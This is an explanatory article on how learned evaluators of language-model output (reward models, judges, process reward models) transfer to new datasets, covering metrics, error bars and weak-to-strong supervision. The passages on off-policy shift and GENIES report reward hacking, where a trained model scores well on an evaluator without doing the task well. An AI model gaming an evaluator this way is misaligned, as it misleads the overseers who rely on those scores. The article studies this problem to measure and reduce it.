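# How well learned evaluators transfer to new tasks, and what synthetic data from strong models adds

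## What a learned evaluator is and what it means for one to transfer

A learned evaluator is a model trained to score or compare the outputs of other models in place of human readers. Developers of language models often need to know which of two responses is better, and for most tasks no program can determine this. They can test code by running it and check a sum against an answer key, but neither method works for comparing two summaries of the same article. People can compare the summaries, but they work slowly and have to be paid.

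An evaluator learns from one set of examples (the source), and its users nearly always apply it to something else (the target). It transfers to the extent that its judgments stay accurate on the target, and often they don't. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained an evaluator on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences between chatbot responses. It picked the preferred response in 79.3% of unseen pairs from HelpSteer3, but in only 61.0% of pairs from Anthropic Helpful, an older dataset that is also about helpfulness. Guessing would give 50%. A common remedy is to add training examples that a stronger model has written or labelled. This may widen what the evaluator can judge or only pass on the stronger model's preferences, and it takes some care to tell which.

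### Three forms and three uses

A reward model takes a prompt and one response and returns a number. Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue and wants an answer fit for a six-year-old. A reward model might return 1.2 for a response about sunlight bouncing around in the air and 0.4 for one about scattering cross-sections. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual construction, which adds a small layer to a language model. The layer turns the model's internal state at the last token of the response into a score.

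A judge model keeps the ability to write. Given an instruction to compare, the user's question and both responses, it writes a few sentences of reasons ("A uses words a child would know") and then a verdict of A, B or a tie. Some judges grade a single response instead. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) trained both forms, and its judge writes a critique before it gives a score. The first attempt, which started from an ordinary 70-billion-parameter chat model, failed, and the paper then switched to a model that already reasoned before answering.

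A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Suppose the question is what 12 pencils cost when a pack of three costs 2 dollars, and the solution has three steps: 12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs; 4 × 2 = 6; so the pencils cost 6 dollars. A process reward model might score these steps 0.98, 0.04 and 0.10. The last score depends on how the model's training data was labelled. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that some training sets label a step by whether it is correct in itself, and others by the chance that the solution still reaches the right answer from there. The third step follows from the second, so it could pass if judged on its own, but it would fail if judged by the chance of reaching the right answer. Two process reward models can therefore disagree about a step even when both work as intended.

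Developers use all three forms of evaluator for three main purposes. They rank models by having a judge compare two systems' responses over many prompts. They also use evaluators for best-of-N selection, which means generating N responses to a prompt and keeping the one that scores highest. Finally, they use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce whatever scores well.

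Evaluator errors affect these uses differently. When an evaluator ranks two systems, random mistakes tend to average out over the prompts. Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring response, so a response that the evaluator overrates is especially likely to be chosen. Reinforcement learning goes further and trains the model toward such responses. The number of evaluator calls also differs, since scoring 16 responses one at a time takes 16 calls, while comparing every pair takes 120.

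Nobody has settled which form of evaluator, judge or reward model, transfers better. Liu and colleagues collected comparisons in which a judge and a reward model shared the same base model. In one, on physics questions from outside the training data, picking among 32 answers gave about 73% accuracy with the judge and 64% with the reward model. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 evaluators on varied user preferences, and reward models ranked highest. But those evaluators differ in training data as well as form, so the ranking is weak evidence about the effect of form alone.

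### From preferences to scores

Training data for a reward model seldom contains scores. It contains pairs, each with a note of which response an annotator preferred. Some annotators also mark how strongly they prefer it, but the usual practice throws that away and keeps only the direction. To get from pairs to numbers, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that response A beats response B in terms of their scores:

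$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the annotator's actual choice:

$$L = -\ln P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

The scores of the two answers about the sky differ by 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. The model therefore gives the annotator's choice a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)), or about 0.69, and the loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. If the annotator had preferred the technical answer, the probability of that choice would have been 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training changes the model's weights to lower the average loss. The size of each pair's push on the score difference is one minus the probability of the annotator's choice, so it is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin have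 little effect.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both changes nothing, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself, and nothing in the loss makes a 1.2 for a poem comparable to a 1.2 for a legal memo. Learning any feature that separates chosen from rejected responses in the training pairs will lower the loss, whether or not that feature is why the response was preferred. Le and colleagues found that the preferred response was the longer one in 59% of pairs in Anthropic Helpful, but in only 34% of pairs in RAIL, a dataset about harmlessness. An evaluator that had learned only to prefer the longer response would beat chance on the first dataset and do far worse than chance on the second.

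The standard measure of an evaluator is pairwise accuracy, the share of response pairs in which the evaluator picks the response labeled as better. Random guessing gets 50%. The measure ignores margins, so a pair scored 1.2 against 0.4 counts the same as one scored 1.2 against 1.19. It also depends on the source of the labels. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, takes its preferences from GPT-4's ratings, so high accuracy on it means agreement with GPT-4.

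### Five ways a target can differ from the source

The prompts may change in subject, difficulty, language or phrasing. Liu and colleagues cite a process reward model trained on mathematics that still worked on physics and chemistry but did markedly worse on psychology and history. Whether a target counts as near or far depends on what the evaluator was trained on. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) tested reward models trained on general chat, with paraphrased or translated chat responses as the near target and mathematics as a far one. It also tested reward models trained on mathematics, with a second set of mathematics problems as the near target and chat as the far one.

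The responses may come from different models. Llama models tend to write short, structured solutions and Qwen models longer ones, so an evaluator trained on one family's responses may be unfamiliar with the other's style. In an experiment by Levine and colleagues that Liu and colleagues report, a reward model scored 72.3% on material like its training data. Translating the prompts lowered its score by 2 points, and replacing some words in the responses with random ones lowered it by nearly 7. Changing either the prompts or the responses can therefore make an evaluator perform worse, but the two changes were not of equal size, so the experiment doesn't show that responses matter more than prompts.

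The annotators' criterion may change while the task stays the same. Zhou and Li test this case. Each item has four responses to one task in different styles, and each response has a prompt that makes it the best fit. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits someone who wants the precise legal meaning, while a longer, chatty one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. The best evaluator got 69.97% of pairs right. Missing information can't explain the errors, because the prompt states what the user wants.

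An evaluator's accuracy also depends on whether it has to compare two responses, grade one, or rank several. Zhou and Li tested the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with several scoring methods. It reached 58.23% pairwise accuracy when it ranked the responses together and 43.77% when it graded each one alone. The second figure is below chance, probably in part because their measure counts ties as errors, and a judge that gives whole-number grades will produce many ties.

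Developers cause the remaining kind of shift themselves when they train a model against the evaluator. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes how this happens. A team samples pairs of responses from a starting model, collects human preferences between them and fits a reward model to those preferences. Reinforcement learning then gradually changes the starting model so that its responses score higher, and they soon stop resembling the ones the reward model was trained on. The scores keep rising while the quality that humans see stalls or falls.

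Ackermann and colleagues show that this problem can remain even with unlimited labeled pairs from the starting model. A reward model only approximates human preferences, and the best approximation for one set of responses is generally not the best for another. Similarly, when a straight line is fitted to one stretch of a curve, adding points from that stretch won't help it fit the next. Experiments in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) support this. Reward models that were accurate on other models' responses but not on those of the model being trained gave poor results and tended to cause reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task well.

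This failure does not always occur. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a run of 100 training steps in which the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy of the model's answers. The run used a small model and questions with an answer key, and a longer one might have exposed a weakness.

In practice these shifts occur together. The average prompt falls from 565 tokens in HelpSteer3 to 162 in Anthropic Helpful, and the average preferred response falls from 389 to 56. The sources of the responses and the annotation rules also change. Le and colleagues therefore do not attribute the drop from 79.3% to 61.0% to any single change. Only part of the drop is a failure of transfer, because a model of the same size trained on Anthropic Helpful reaches only 72.6% there.

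### Coverage and transfer

An evaluator can do well on a task because the task was in its training data. Its success counts as transfer only if the task was absent from that data and what the evaluator learned elsewhere carried over.

Adding data makes it easy to confuse coverage with transfer. Suppose a team has a process reward model that works on mathematics and fails on law. They add synthetic examples in law, philosophy and biology, and accuracy rises in all three. The evaluator is now more useful, but the gains show only that its training covers more fields. To learn about transfer, the team would have to test it on a field they left out, such as economics. Liu and colleagues conclude from the literature that most efforts of this kind help only with the shifts the data was designed to address.

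A team that knows which tasks its evaluator will face may need only training data that covers them. Coverage doesn't help with requests that nobody foresaw, or when a model in training drifts toward responses that no dataset contains. The difference between coverage and transfer is also a matter of degree, since a new set of mathematics problems may be only partly new to the evaluator. A claim that an evaluator "generalises" therefore means little without a description of its training data.

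### What a teacher supplies

Synthetic data are training examples in which a model produced some of the content: the prompts, the responses, the labels or the written reasons. The strong model that does this work is called the teacher. The teacher may do all of the work or only one part, such as choosing between responses that other models wrote.

Teams use a teacher mainly because human labels are slow and expensive. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a typical small contract with a data vendor, in which the buyer pays about half a million dollars for six weeks of weekly deliveries and often has to discard the early batches. Buyers have to book weeks ahead to get people qualified to judge mathematics or code. Step-by-step labels, which process reward models need, cost even more.

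Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate that a human-labelled pair costs about 1.30 dollars, counting only the annotators' pay, and a synthetic pair one to two cents. A thousand dollars buys 769 human pairs or between 50,000 and 100,000 synthetic ones. When they trained chat models on each, synthetic data matched or beat human data at every equal budget, but adding more of it usually stopped helping within the first few hundred dollars. On helpfulness, two of the three model families did better with 13,000 dollars' worth of human data than they ever did with synthetic data. The researchers suspect that synthetic data stopped helping because one small model wrote every example and one judge labelled them all, so further examples added little new. Their experiment concerns chat models, and evaluators could behave differently, but an evaluator's training data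 can also run out of variety.

Adding more labels also doesn't correct a teacher's systematic errors. The labelling judge in that study voted 32 times on each pair, and on helpfulness 91.9% of its votes agreed with its own majority. Banerjee and colleagues point out that this consistency doesn't show that its preferences match people's. If the judge reliably favours a certain tone, voting will preserve that error, and an evaluator trained on its labels will probably learn it.

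This suggests that a team should first measure how far its evaluator transfers and check whether the test score predicts how well it will work in the intended use. If the evaluator falls short, the team needs to find out why before generating data, because a teacher can supply missing subjects but cannot establish which criterion users care about. After generating data, the team can test separately whether it widened coverage and whether it carried over the teacher's biases. Both tests require a small set of target examples with trusted human labels, kept out of training. It is better to collect that set before generating any data, because a test labelled by the teacher cannot reveal where the teacher is wrong.

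## Measuring transfer by training on one dataset and testing on others

The most direct way to measure transfer is to take several preference datasets, split each into a training part and a test part, train one evaluator per dataset, and test every evaluator on every test part. The results fill a grid with a row for each training dataset and a column for each test. Here is an invented example with two datasets, one of chat responses and one of answers to legal questions:

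| Trained on | Tested on chat | Tested on law |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 74% | 58% |
| Law | 61% | 70% |

Comparing accuracies down a column shows the transfer gap because the test stays the same. In the law column, the evaluator trained on chat scores 70 − 58 = 12 points lower than the one trained on law, so the transfer gap from chat to law is 12 points. The gap from law to chat is 74 − 61 = 13 points. The 16-point fall along the top row doesn't isolate transfer because the law test may be harder, since even the evaluator trained on law gets only 70% of it right.

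The method requires training, so it doesn't suit a team that has only someone else's finished evaluator. Six datasets require six evaluators and 36 tests, and doing each training run three times raises this to 18 evaluators and 108 tests.

### Reading a real grid

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) contains a grid for ordinary reward models and three datasets: HH, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness; Skywork, a set of about 80,000 pairs; and UltraFeedback.

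| Trained on | Tested on HH | Tested on Skywork | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 72.2% | 74.0% | 71.1% |
| Skywork | 61.9% | 92.6% | 71.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 58.1% | 82.6% | 81.1% |

The model trained on HH did better on Skywork than on HH, evidently because Skywork's pairs are easy to put in order and HH's are hard. It still scored 18.6 points below the model trained on Skywork, which got 92.6% on the same test. That gap is the largest in the grid, and it can't be seen from the top row alone. The gap in the other direction, from Skywork to HH, is 10.3 points, so one number can't describe how far apart two datasets are.

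Two training methods can produce evaluators that perform similarly on their own datasets but differently on others. *HAF-RM* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary reward models with scorers trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a language model to give preferred responses a higher probability, and those probabilities, measured against the original model's, serve as scores. On their own datasets, the two methods were within 3 points of each other on average for each of three base models. When the scorers trained on chat data were tested on other chat datasets, the ordinary reward models got between 55% and 68% right and the DPO scorers between 44% and 59%. The difference was much smaller on safety data.

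A grid can also mislead if its datasets differ in size, because an evaluator with more training data may do better on every test set. Anthropic Helpful's training split has 115,396 pairs, for example, and HelpSteer3's has 17,708. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) avoided this problem by training four evaluators, each on 10,000 pairs from a different dataset, and testing them all on UltraFeedback, which fills one column of a grid. How well the training comparisons covered the test comparisons helped explain which evaluator did best, even after accounting for the size of the score differences.

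Training and test data also need to be checked for overlap. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025), which tested evaluators of responses about images, kept all test images out of the training sets. Text datasets need the same precaution for prompts, including those that appear in more than one dataset.

### How much of a gap could be chance

A different sample of 400 legal questions would have given somewhat different percentages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas for this. An accuracy of *p* on *n* pairs has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If an analyst treats the two results in the law column as independent, the standard error of the gap is

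$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{400} + \frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{400}} \approx 0.034$$

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 6.6 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 19 points. Halving the margin would take four times as many test pairs.

The two results are not really independent, though, because both evaluators judged the same 400 pairs. Suppose both were right on 200 pairs, only the law-trained one on 80, only the chat-trained one on 32, and neither on 88. The totals are still 280 and 232, or 70% and 58%. The 288 pairs on which they were both right or both wrong contribute nothing to the gap, which comes entirely from the other 112. A paired test works with the difference on each pair:

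$$\sqrt{\frac{112/400 - 0.12^2}{400}} \approx 0.026$$

This gives a margin of about 5.1 points. The paired margin is smaller because some legal questions are hard for both evaluators. A sample with many hard questions lowers both scores and leaves the difference mostly unchanged. If the two evaluators had both been right only as often as expected by chance, on about 162 pairs, the paired margin would have been 6.6 points again.

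*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that the variance of a paired difference is usually close to *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of one model's score. In the example, this rule of thumb gives 4.5 points. The rule comes from models that answer questions, so it is only a rough guide for evaluators, but it helps when a paper reports only accuracies.

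These formulas assume that the test pairs are independent. Preference datasets can break that assumption, since four responses to one prompt yield six pairs, and an evaluator that misunderstands the prompt may get all six wrong. Miller gives a correction for such clusters. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the corrected standard error was about three times the uncorrected one. A large grid will also contain some striking results by chance, since about one gap in 24 will fall outside its own 95% margin.

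### Why one training run is not enough

The margin above describes two particular evaluators and leaves out how much the results would change if the team retrained them with another random seed. The seed sets things like the order of the examples and the starting values of the scoring layer. Suppose three chat-trained evaluators that differ only in their seed got 62%, 58% and 54% on law. A team that trained only one of them could report a transfer gap as small as 8 points or as large as 16, depending on the seed.

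A test on the source data won't reveal poor transfer. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) trained 25 reward models that had almost the same accuracy on familiar data but diverged on unfamiliar data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) had already found a similar effect in image classifiers, where changing only the random seed could substantially change how they handled corrupted pictures. Several rules can fit the source data equally well but give different results elsewhere, and training can settle on any of them.

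Le and colleagues trained every model with three seeds, and the standard deviations stayed below 0.8 points even on other datasets, but their runs all started from the same public Llama and Qwen models. The reward models in *Helping or Herding?* disagreed most when they came from different pretraining runs, which hardly any team can repeat. Fine-tuning with a few seeds takes little compute and is worth doing, but it probably understates the variation. The test set still needs its own margin of error because, as Wang points out, repeated runs on the same questions can't show how much the result depended on which questions were in the test.

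### What disagreement among labellers does to the numbers

Accuracy can't reach 100% if the test labels are unreliable, and for matters of preference they always are to some extent. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), two people scored each response from 1 to 5 after half an hour of training, using a detailed rubric and a reference answer. They gave the same score 52.2% of the time and were one point apart another 30.7%.

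Suppose a label is right with probability *q*, an evaluator is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the measured accuracy is

$$aq + (1-a)(1-q)$$

If 85% of the labels on a two-choice test are correct (*q* = 0.85), a perfect evaluator scores 85%. An evaluator that is right 80% of the time scores 71%, and one that is right 60% of the time scores 57%, so a real gap of 20 points between them shows up as 14. A small transfer gap on a noisy test is therefore weak evidence of good transfer.

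The independence assumption rarely holds exactly, because disagreement is concentrated in certain examples. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates considerable label noise in datasets labelled by people and by models, and describes it as worst for complex or ambiguous prompts. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) held back one annotator's vote on HelpSteer3 pairs and compared it with the others. Agreement was 3.65 points higher where the other annotators had expressed stronger preferences. If the wrong labels fall mostly on pairs where both evaluators do no better than chance, they shrink the gap less than the formula suggests.

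A good precaution is to get several human labels per test pair and report accuracy separately for the pairs on which people agree. The evaluator's own scores won't identify the pairs on which they disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models' scores for two responses differed about as much when annotators disagreed as when they agreed.

A transfer gap can also overstate how poorly an evaluator transfers. An evaluator trained on target data learns its annotators' habits along with the task. If the annotators of the law dataset liked answers that cite statutes, the law-trained evaluator would gain points on their test that the chat-trained one could not gain through better legal judgment.

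### Six datasets and a weak supervisor

Le and colleagues measured one evaluator at 79.3% on HelpSteer3 and 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful as part of a larger experiment. They used three datasets about helpfulness (those two and UltraFeedback) and three about harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). They tested each evaluator on its own dataset and on the other two in its category. They did this with one Llama and one Qwen model, for a total of 24 transfers between datasets.

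For evaluators trained on the datasets' own labels, the average transfer gap was 5.22 points. Calculated from their accuracies, the mean gap was 8.4 points among the helpfulness datasets and 2.0 among the harmlessness ones. In four of the 24 cases the gap was negative. For example, the Llama evaluator trained on RAIL got 96.5% of the PKU-SafeRLHF test right, while the one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself got 89.3%. The accuracy of an evaluator trained on the target data is therefore a reference point, not an upper limit. The training labels in PKU-SafeRLHF may be noisier than its test labels, but the accuracies alone aren't enough to confirm this.

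The main experiment concerned a different problem. People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are better than they are at the task in question, and researchers imitate this by having a weak model supervise a strong one. Le and colleagues divided each training set in half. A small model, with 1 billion parameters for Llama and 1.7 billion for Qwen, learned from the original labels on the first half. It then labelled the second half, giving for each pair the probability that one response was better. An 8-billion-parameter student from the same family trained on those labels alone. (This is the reverse of the usual arrangement for synthetic data, in which the labelling model is the stronger one.)

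They used three measures. Write *A<sub>w</sub>*(*S*, *T*) for the accuracy on dataset *T* of the weak model trained on *S*, and *A<sub>m</sub>*(*S*, *T*) for that of its student. The raw gain is the student's improvement over the weak model on the source:

$$\text{WRG} = A_m(S,S) - A_w(S,S)$$

The absolute out-of-distribution gain is the same comparison on a target that neither model has trained on:

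$$\text{AOG} = A_m(S,T) - A_w(S,T)$$

The net transfer score subtracts from this any loss on the source:

$$\text{NTS} = \text{AOG} - \max\big(0,\; A_w(S,S) - A_m(S,S)\big)$$

The third measure, the net transfer score, is needed because a student can improve on another dataset while getting worse on its source dataset. In a method called SEAM, the strong model writes reasons based on stated principles, and the weak model uses them to choose the label. With Llama models and HelpSteer3 as the source dataset, the SEAM student scored 62.91% on Anthropic Helpful, 9.95 points above the weak model's 52.96%. On HelpSteer3 itself, it scored 58.36%, 15.67 points below the weak model's 74.03%. Its net transfer score is 9.95 − 15.67 = −5.72.

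That verdict is fair only if the evaluator will have to work on both the source and the target, because the net score counts a point lost on the source as heavily as a point gained on the target. SEAM did better on Anthropic Helpful than any other Llama evaluator trained on HelpSteer3, including the one that had the original labels (60.98%), so a team that cared only about material like Anthropic Helpful should have chosen it.

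### Representation anchoring

Le and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning on one dataset damages knowledge that the student already had. A pretrained model's internal states contain much that is useful for judging text in general, and training on weak labels from a single source may push those states toward whatever is peculiar to that source. Their method, ANCHOR, adds a penalty for moving too far. During training, a frozen copy of the original model reads the same two responses as the student. The penalty *D* is the average squared difference between the internal states of the two models at the final layer, taken over the tokens of each response and added up for the pair. The student minimises

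$$L = L_{\text{weak}} + \lambda D$$

where *L*<sub>weak</sub> is the ordinary loss on the weak model's labels and λ, set to 0.0001, controls the strength of the penalty. The frozen copy adds about 14% to the training time, and the team can discard it afterwards.

ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with SEAM and two simpler methods. The comparisons cover 12 raw gains, 24 out-of-distribution gains and 24 net scores. The last two sets overlap heavily because the net score equals the out-of-distribution gain whenever source accuracy hasn't fallen. On target accuracy alone, ANCHOR came first in 11 of 24 cases and SEAM in 7.

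Anchoring failed outright with Qwen when the source was HelpSteer3 and the target was Anthropic Helpful. The anchored student scored 56.82% on the target, 2.61 points below its weak supervisor. Changing the penalty strength or the layer didn't help. The weak labels explain little of this failure, because a Qwen student trained on the original labels scored only 58.40%. The SEAM student reached 67.63%, so the underlying model could perform much better on this target than it did with anchoring. However, SEAM again greatly reduced performance on the source.

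The evidence for the proposed mechanism is also mixed. Anchored students stayed closer to the original model than students trained by the two simpler methods. But a penalty a hundred times stronger kept them even closer and made them less accurate. Le and colleagues conclude that moderate drift works best, and they don't claim that drift is the only cause of poor transfer.

### What the gain measures leave out

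An evaluator can improve substantially on its weak supervisor and still be poor. The anchored Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 gained 8.19 points on Anthropic Helpful, where its weak supervisor's accuracy was close to chance. The student's accuracy was 61.15%, still 11.5 points below that of an evaluator trained on Anthropic Helpful. By contrast, a Llama student trained on Anthropic Harmless gained nothing on RAIL but got 88.49% right.

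Studies of this kind often report the share of the performance gap that the student recovers, which is the student's gain over the weak model divided by the gain of a strong model trained on the original labels. Le and colleagues warn that this ratio can take extreme values when the denominator is small, and say they report it for comparison with earlier work. For one Qwen student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, the ratio was 1537.5%. The weak model's accuracy was 87.97%, the student's 89.20% and the strong model's 88.05%, so the student's gain of 1.23 points was divided by 0.08. On a test of 1,222 pairs, 0.08 points is about one pair. The two accuracies in the denominator had standard deviations of 0.48 and 0.42 points across seeds, so another set of runs could easily have made the ratio negative.

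The more informative calculation in their paper splits a student's shortfall on a target dataset into two parts. The first is the transfer gap, the loss from training on a different dataset even with its original labels, which averaged 5.22 points. The second is the additional loss from training on weak labels instead, which averaged 1.15 points for the plain method, 2.83 for SEAM and 0.23 for ANCHOR. Anchoring therefore removed most of the loss from weak supervision, but that loss was already small compared with the transfer gap.

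### GENIES and the shifts that exposed a shortcut

A grid of datasets can measure a transfer gap without explaining it, because whole datasets differ in many ways at once. In an earlier project, *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) chose source and target pairs to help explain such gaps. The project covered 69 shifts in eight categories, using small training sets and LLaMA-30B, an open model of that year. Most of the shifts were simply large, such as training on cooking questions and testing on mathematics, or training on easy puzzles and testing on hard ones. The others tested for particular mistakes. In one, the preferred response was always the shorter one in training and always the longer one in the test.

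Their measures divide by what the model is capable of, so that an evaluator doesn't lose marks for Spanish when the underlying model barely knows Spanish. Let *S* be the accuracy on the target after training on the source. Let *T* be the accuracy after training on target data, with misleading cues removed where necessary, and let *Z* be the accuracy with no training at all. For *Z*, the untrained model picks whichever response has the lower perplexity, meaning the one whose words it finds more predictable. Then

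$$\text{Elicitation} = \frac{S}{T} \qquad\qquad \text{Differential elicitation} = \frac{S - Z}{T}$$

The transfer gap is *T* − *S*, so elicitation expresses the same comparison as a ratio.

The ratio makes poor evaluators look better than they are because guessing already gets 50% right. If training on target data gives 70%, guessing has an elicitation of 50/70 = 0.71. In the invented example, the chat-trained evaluator has an elicitation of 58/70 = 0.83 on law, although it is only 8 points above guessing and the law-trained evaluator is 20 points above. Subtracting 50 from both numbers gives 8/20 = 0.40, which is a fairer description, but this corrected ratio becomes unstable when *T* is close to 50%.

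Differential elicitation was meant to measure only what training adds, but it too can give random guessing a positive score. One of the tests asks for wrong answers to science questions. The untrained model tends to pick the right answers because they are more predictable, so it scores far below 50%. Random guessing then gets a differential elicitation of 0.36. Anyone who uses either measure should report the raw accuracies alongside it.

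LLaMA-30B did very well on the large shifts. After training only on Python programming tasks, it reached 84% accuracy on questions about US history and an elicitation of 87%. (A table caption in the paper instead gives the accuracy as 90%.) A reader could easily have concluded that the model had learned to judge whether a response follows the instruction, whatever the subject.

Evaluators transferred poorly on the probing shifts. The one trained on Python scored 42% on the test that asks for wrong answers, and one trained on US history scored 12% on a test whose instructions call for unhelpful responses. Evaluators also preferred disobedient responses when the prompt mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying. In all these cases, the evaluator favoured text one would expect to find on the internet, where people mostly give correct and helpful answers and accept rewards.

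Across the 69 shifts, the trained evaluator tended to do well where the untrained model did well, with a correlation of 0.7. On average, it was right on 66% of target examples and agreed with the untrained model on 70%. It therefore chose the more predictable response slightly more often than the one that followed the instruction.

Clymer and colleagues were less sure why evaluators relied on predictability. Their results gave little support to the simplest explanation, that evaluators learned this shortcut from the source, where the better response was usually also the more predictable one. How much evaluators relied on predictability correlated only weakly (0.2) with how well it worked in training, and evaluators trained on sources where the better response was usually less predictable did not learn the opposite rule. The researchers suggest instead that fine-tuning draws on whatever features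 pretraining made prominent, such as a helpful and agreeable manner, but they call their evidence for this weak. Larger models did better on the large shifts but not on the probing ones, and their mistakes overlapped more with those of the untrained model.

For a benchmark, Clymer and colleagues selected 15 varied shifts on which ordinary fine-tuning did badly, and tested seven methods on them. The best one leaves the model unchanged and looks for a direction in its internal states that separates good responses from bad ones. Even this method was close to random guessing or worse on 6 of the 15 shifts. Because the shifts were chosen for difficulty, 6 in 15 is not an estimate of how often evaluators fail in general. Ordinary fine-tuning transferred less well than the best method, though it had the highest accuracy on familiar data (94% against 86%).

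Replacing 6 of the 650 training examples (about 1%) with examples from the target was often enough to change an evaluator's behaviour completely. But the preference for shorter responses persisted even when 10% of the examples contradicted it.

Evaluators have improved a great deal since 2023, but Zhou and Li found in 2026 that shifts in what the user wants still cause problems.

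## Testing an evaluator that someone else has trained

Most teams download a finished evaluator or pay for access to one, so they can't fill in a grid of training sources and test targets. But they can run the evaluator on any pairs and compare it with others on the same pairs. The pairs can come from test sets published with other evaluators, new examples labeled by people, a fixed benchmark, or a search for pairs on which evaluators disagree. These tests differ in cost and in what a good score means.

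### Other evaluators' test sets

Developers who release an evaluator often release its test set too, so trying one evaluator on another's test takes only computing time. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) did this in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* with four early judge models of 7 or 13 billion parameters. They changed the judges' prompts as little as possible and ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tests for comparison. The first three columns of results show how often each judge's verdict matched the label. On Prometheus's test the judge grades a single response, so the last column shows the correlation between its grades and the labels.

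| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Source of the labels* | *GPT-4* | *people* | *people* | *GPT-4* |
| JudgeLM | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.398 |
| PandaLM | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.417 |
| Auto-J | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.614 |
| Prometheus | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | 0.864 |
| Prometheus, grading each answer separately | 54.2% | 45.3% | 47.8% | – |
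| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% | 64.4% | 42.7% | 0.636 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.742 |

Prometheus beat GPT-4 on its own test but scored only 24.6% on JudgeLM's. Much of the drop came from the format of JudgeLM's test, which requires a choice between two responses, whereas Prometheus had learned to grade one at a time. When the researchers had it grade each response separately and compared the grades, it scored 54.2%, which narrowed its gap to JudgeLM from 58 points to 28. The same change raised its score on Auto-J's test from 16.2% to 47.8%, ahead of JudgeLM, PandaLM and GPT-3.5. Anyone testing someone else's evaluator should therefore start with the format it was trained for.

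GPT-4 labeled both the training data and the tests for two of the judges, JudgeLM and Prometheus. A high score on those tests means agreement with GPT-4, and may mean agreement with only one particular GPT-4 set-up. GPT-4 itself reached a correlation of only 0.742 with labels that GPT-4 had written. The version or the prompt probably differed, and Prometheus had learned to match the particular set-up that produced its labels. GPT-4 came first on both tests with human labels.

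Auto-J did better than PandaLM on PandaLM's own test, so transfer didn't fail everywhere. But Auto-J is nearly twice as large and started from a different base model. Testing finished evaluators on each other's test sets can show that one is weak on some material, but rarely shows why.

Huang and colleagues also used LLMBar, a benchmark that includes four sets of trick pairs. In each pair, one answer is correct and the other is wrong but looks better, for example because it is more fluent or longer. They tested Prometheus in its smaller, 7-billion-parameter version. The judges picked the correct answer in 16.5% to 46.8% of the trick pairs, depending on the judge and the set. All of these results are below the 50% expected from guessing, so the judges favoured polish fairly consistently. GPT-4 scored between 64.2% and 76.6%. On LLMBar's ordinary pairs, the judges scored 53% to 70% and GPT-4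 scored 93.5%.

A judge's score on its own test set is a poor guide to how well it transfers to new tasks. Researchers trained a small classifier, about a twentieth the size of a 7-billion-parameter model, on JudgeLM's data. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, almost the same as JudgeLM itself. Both had learned to reproduce the same set of labels, and a test built like the training data couldn't distinguish them.

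Another easy test is to change the criterion in the prompt and see whether accuracy changes. On a test of factual accuracy in question answering, Auto-J got 58.3% with a prompt about factuality and 59.6% with its usual general prompt. Huang and colleagues conclude that such judges have lost the ability to follow new instructions, but in their own results the adapted prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy on a safety test from 71.8% to 86.9%.

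They also looked for a way to tell, without labels, where a judge is likely to be wrong. Their indicator measures how widely the judge spreads its probability over possible next words, then subtracts the same measure for the base model it was trained from. JudgeLM got 79.8% right on the half of PandaLM's test that this indicator marked as most certain, against 67.5% on a random half. The method needs the word probabilities of both models, so it won't work with an evaluator that returns only a verdict.

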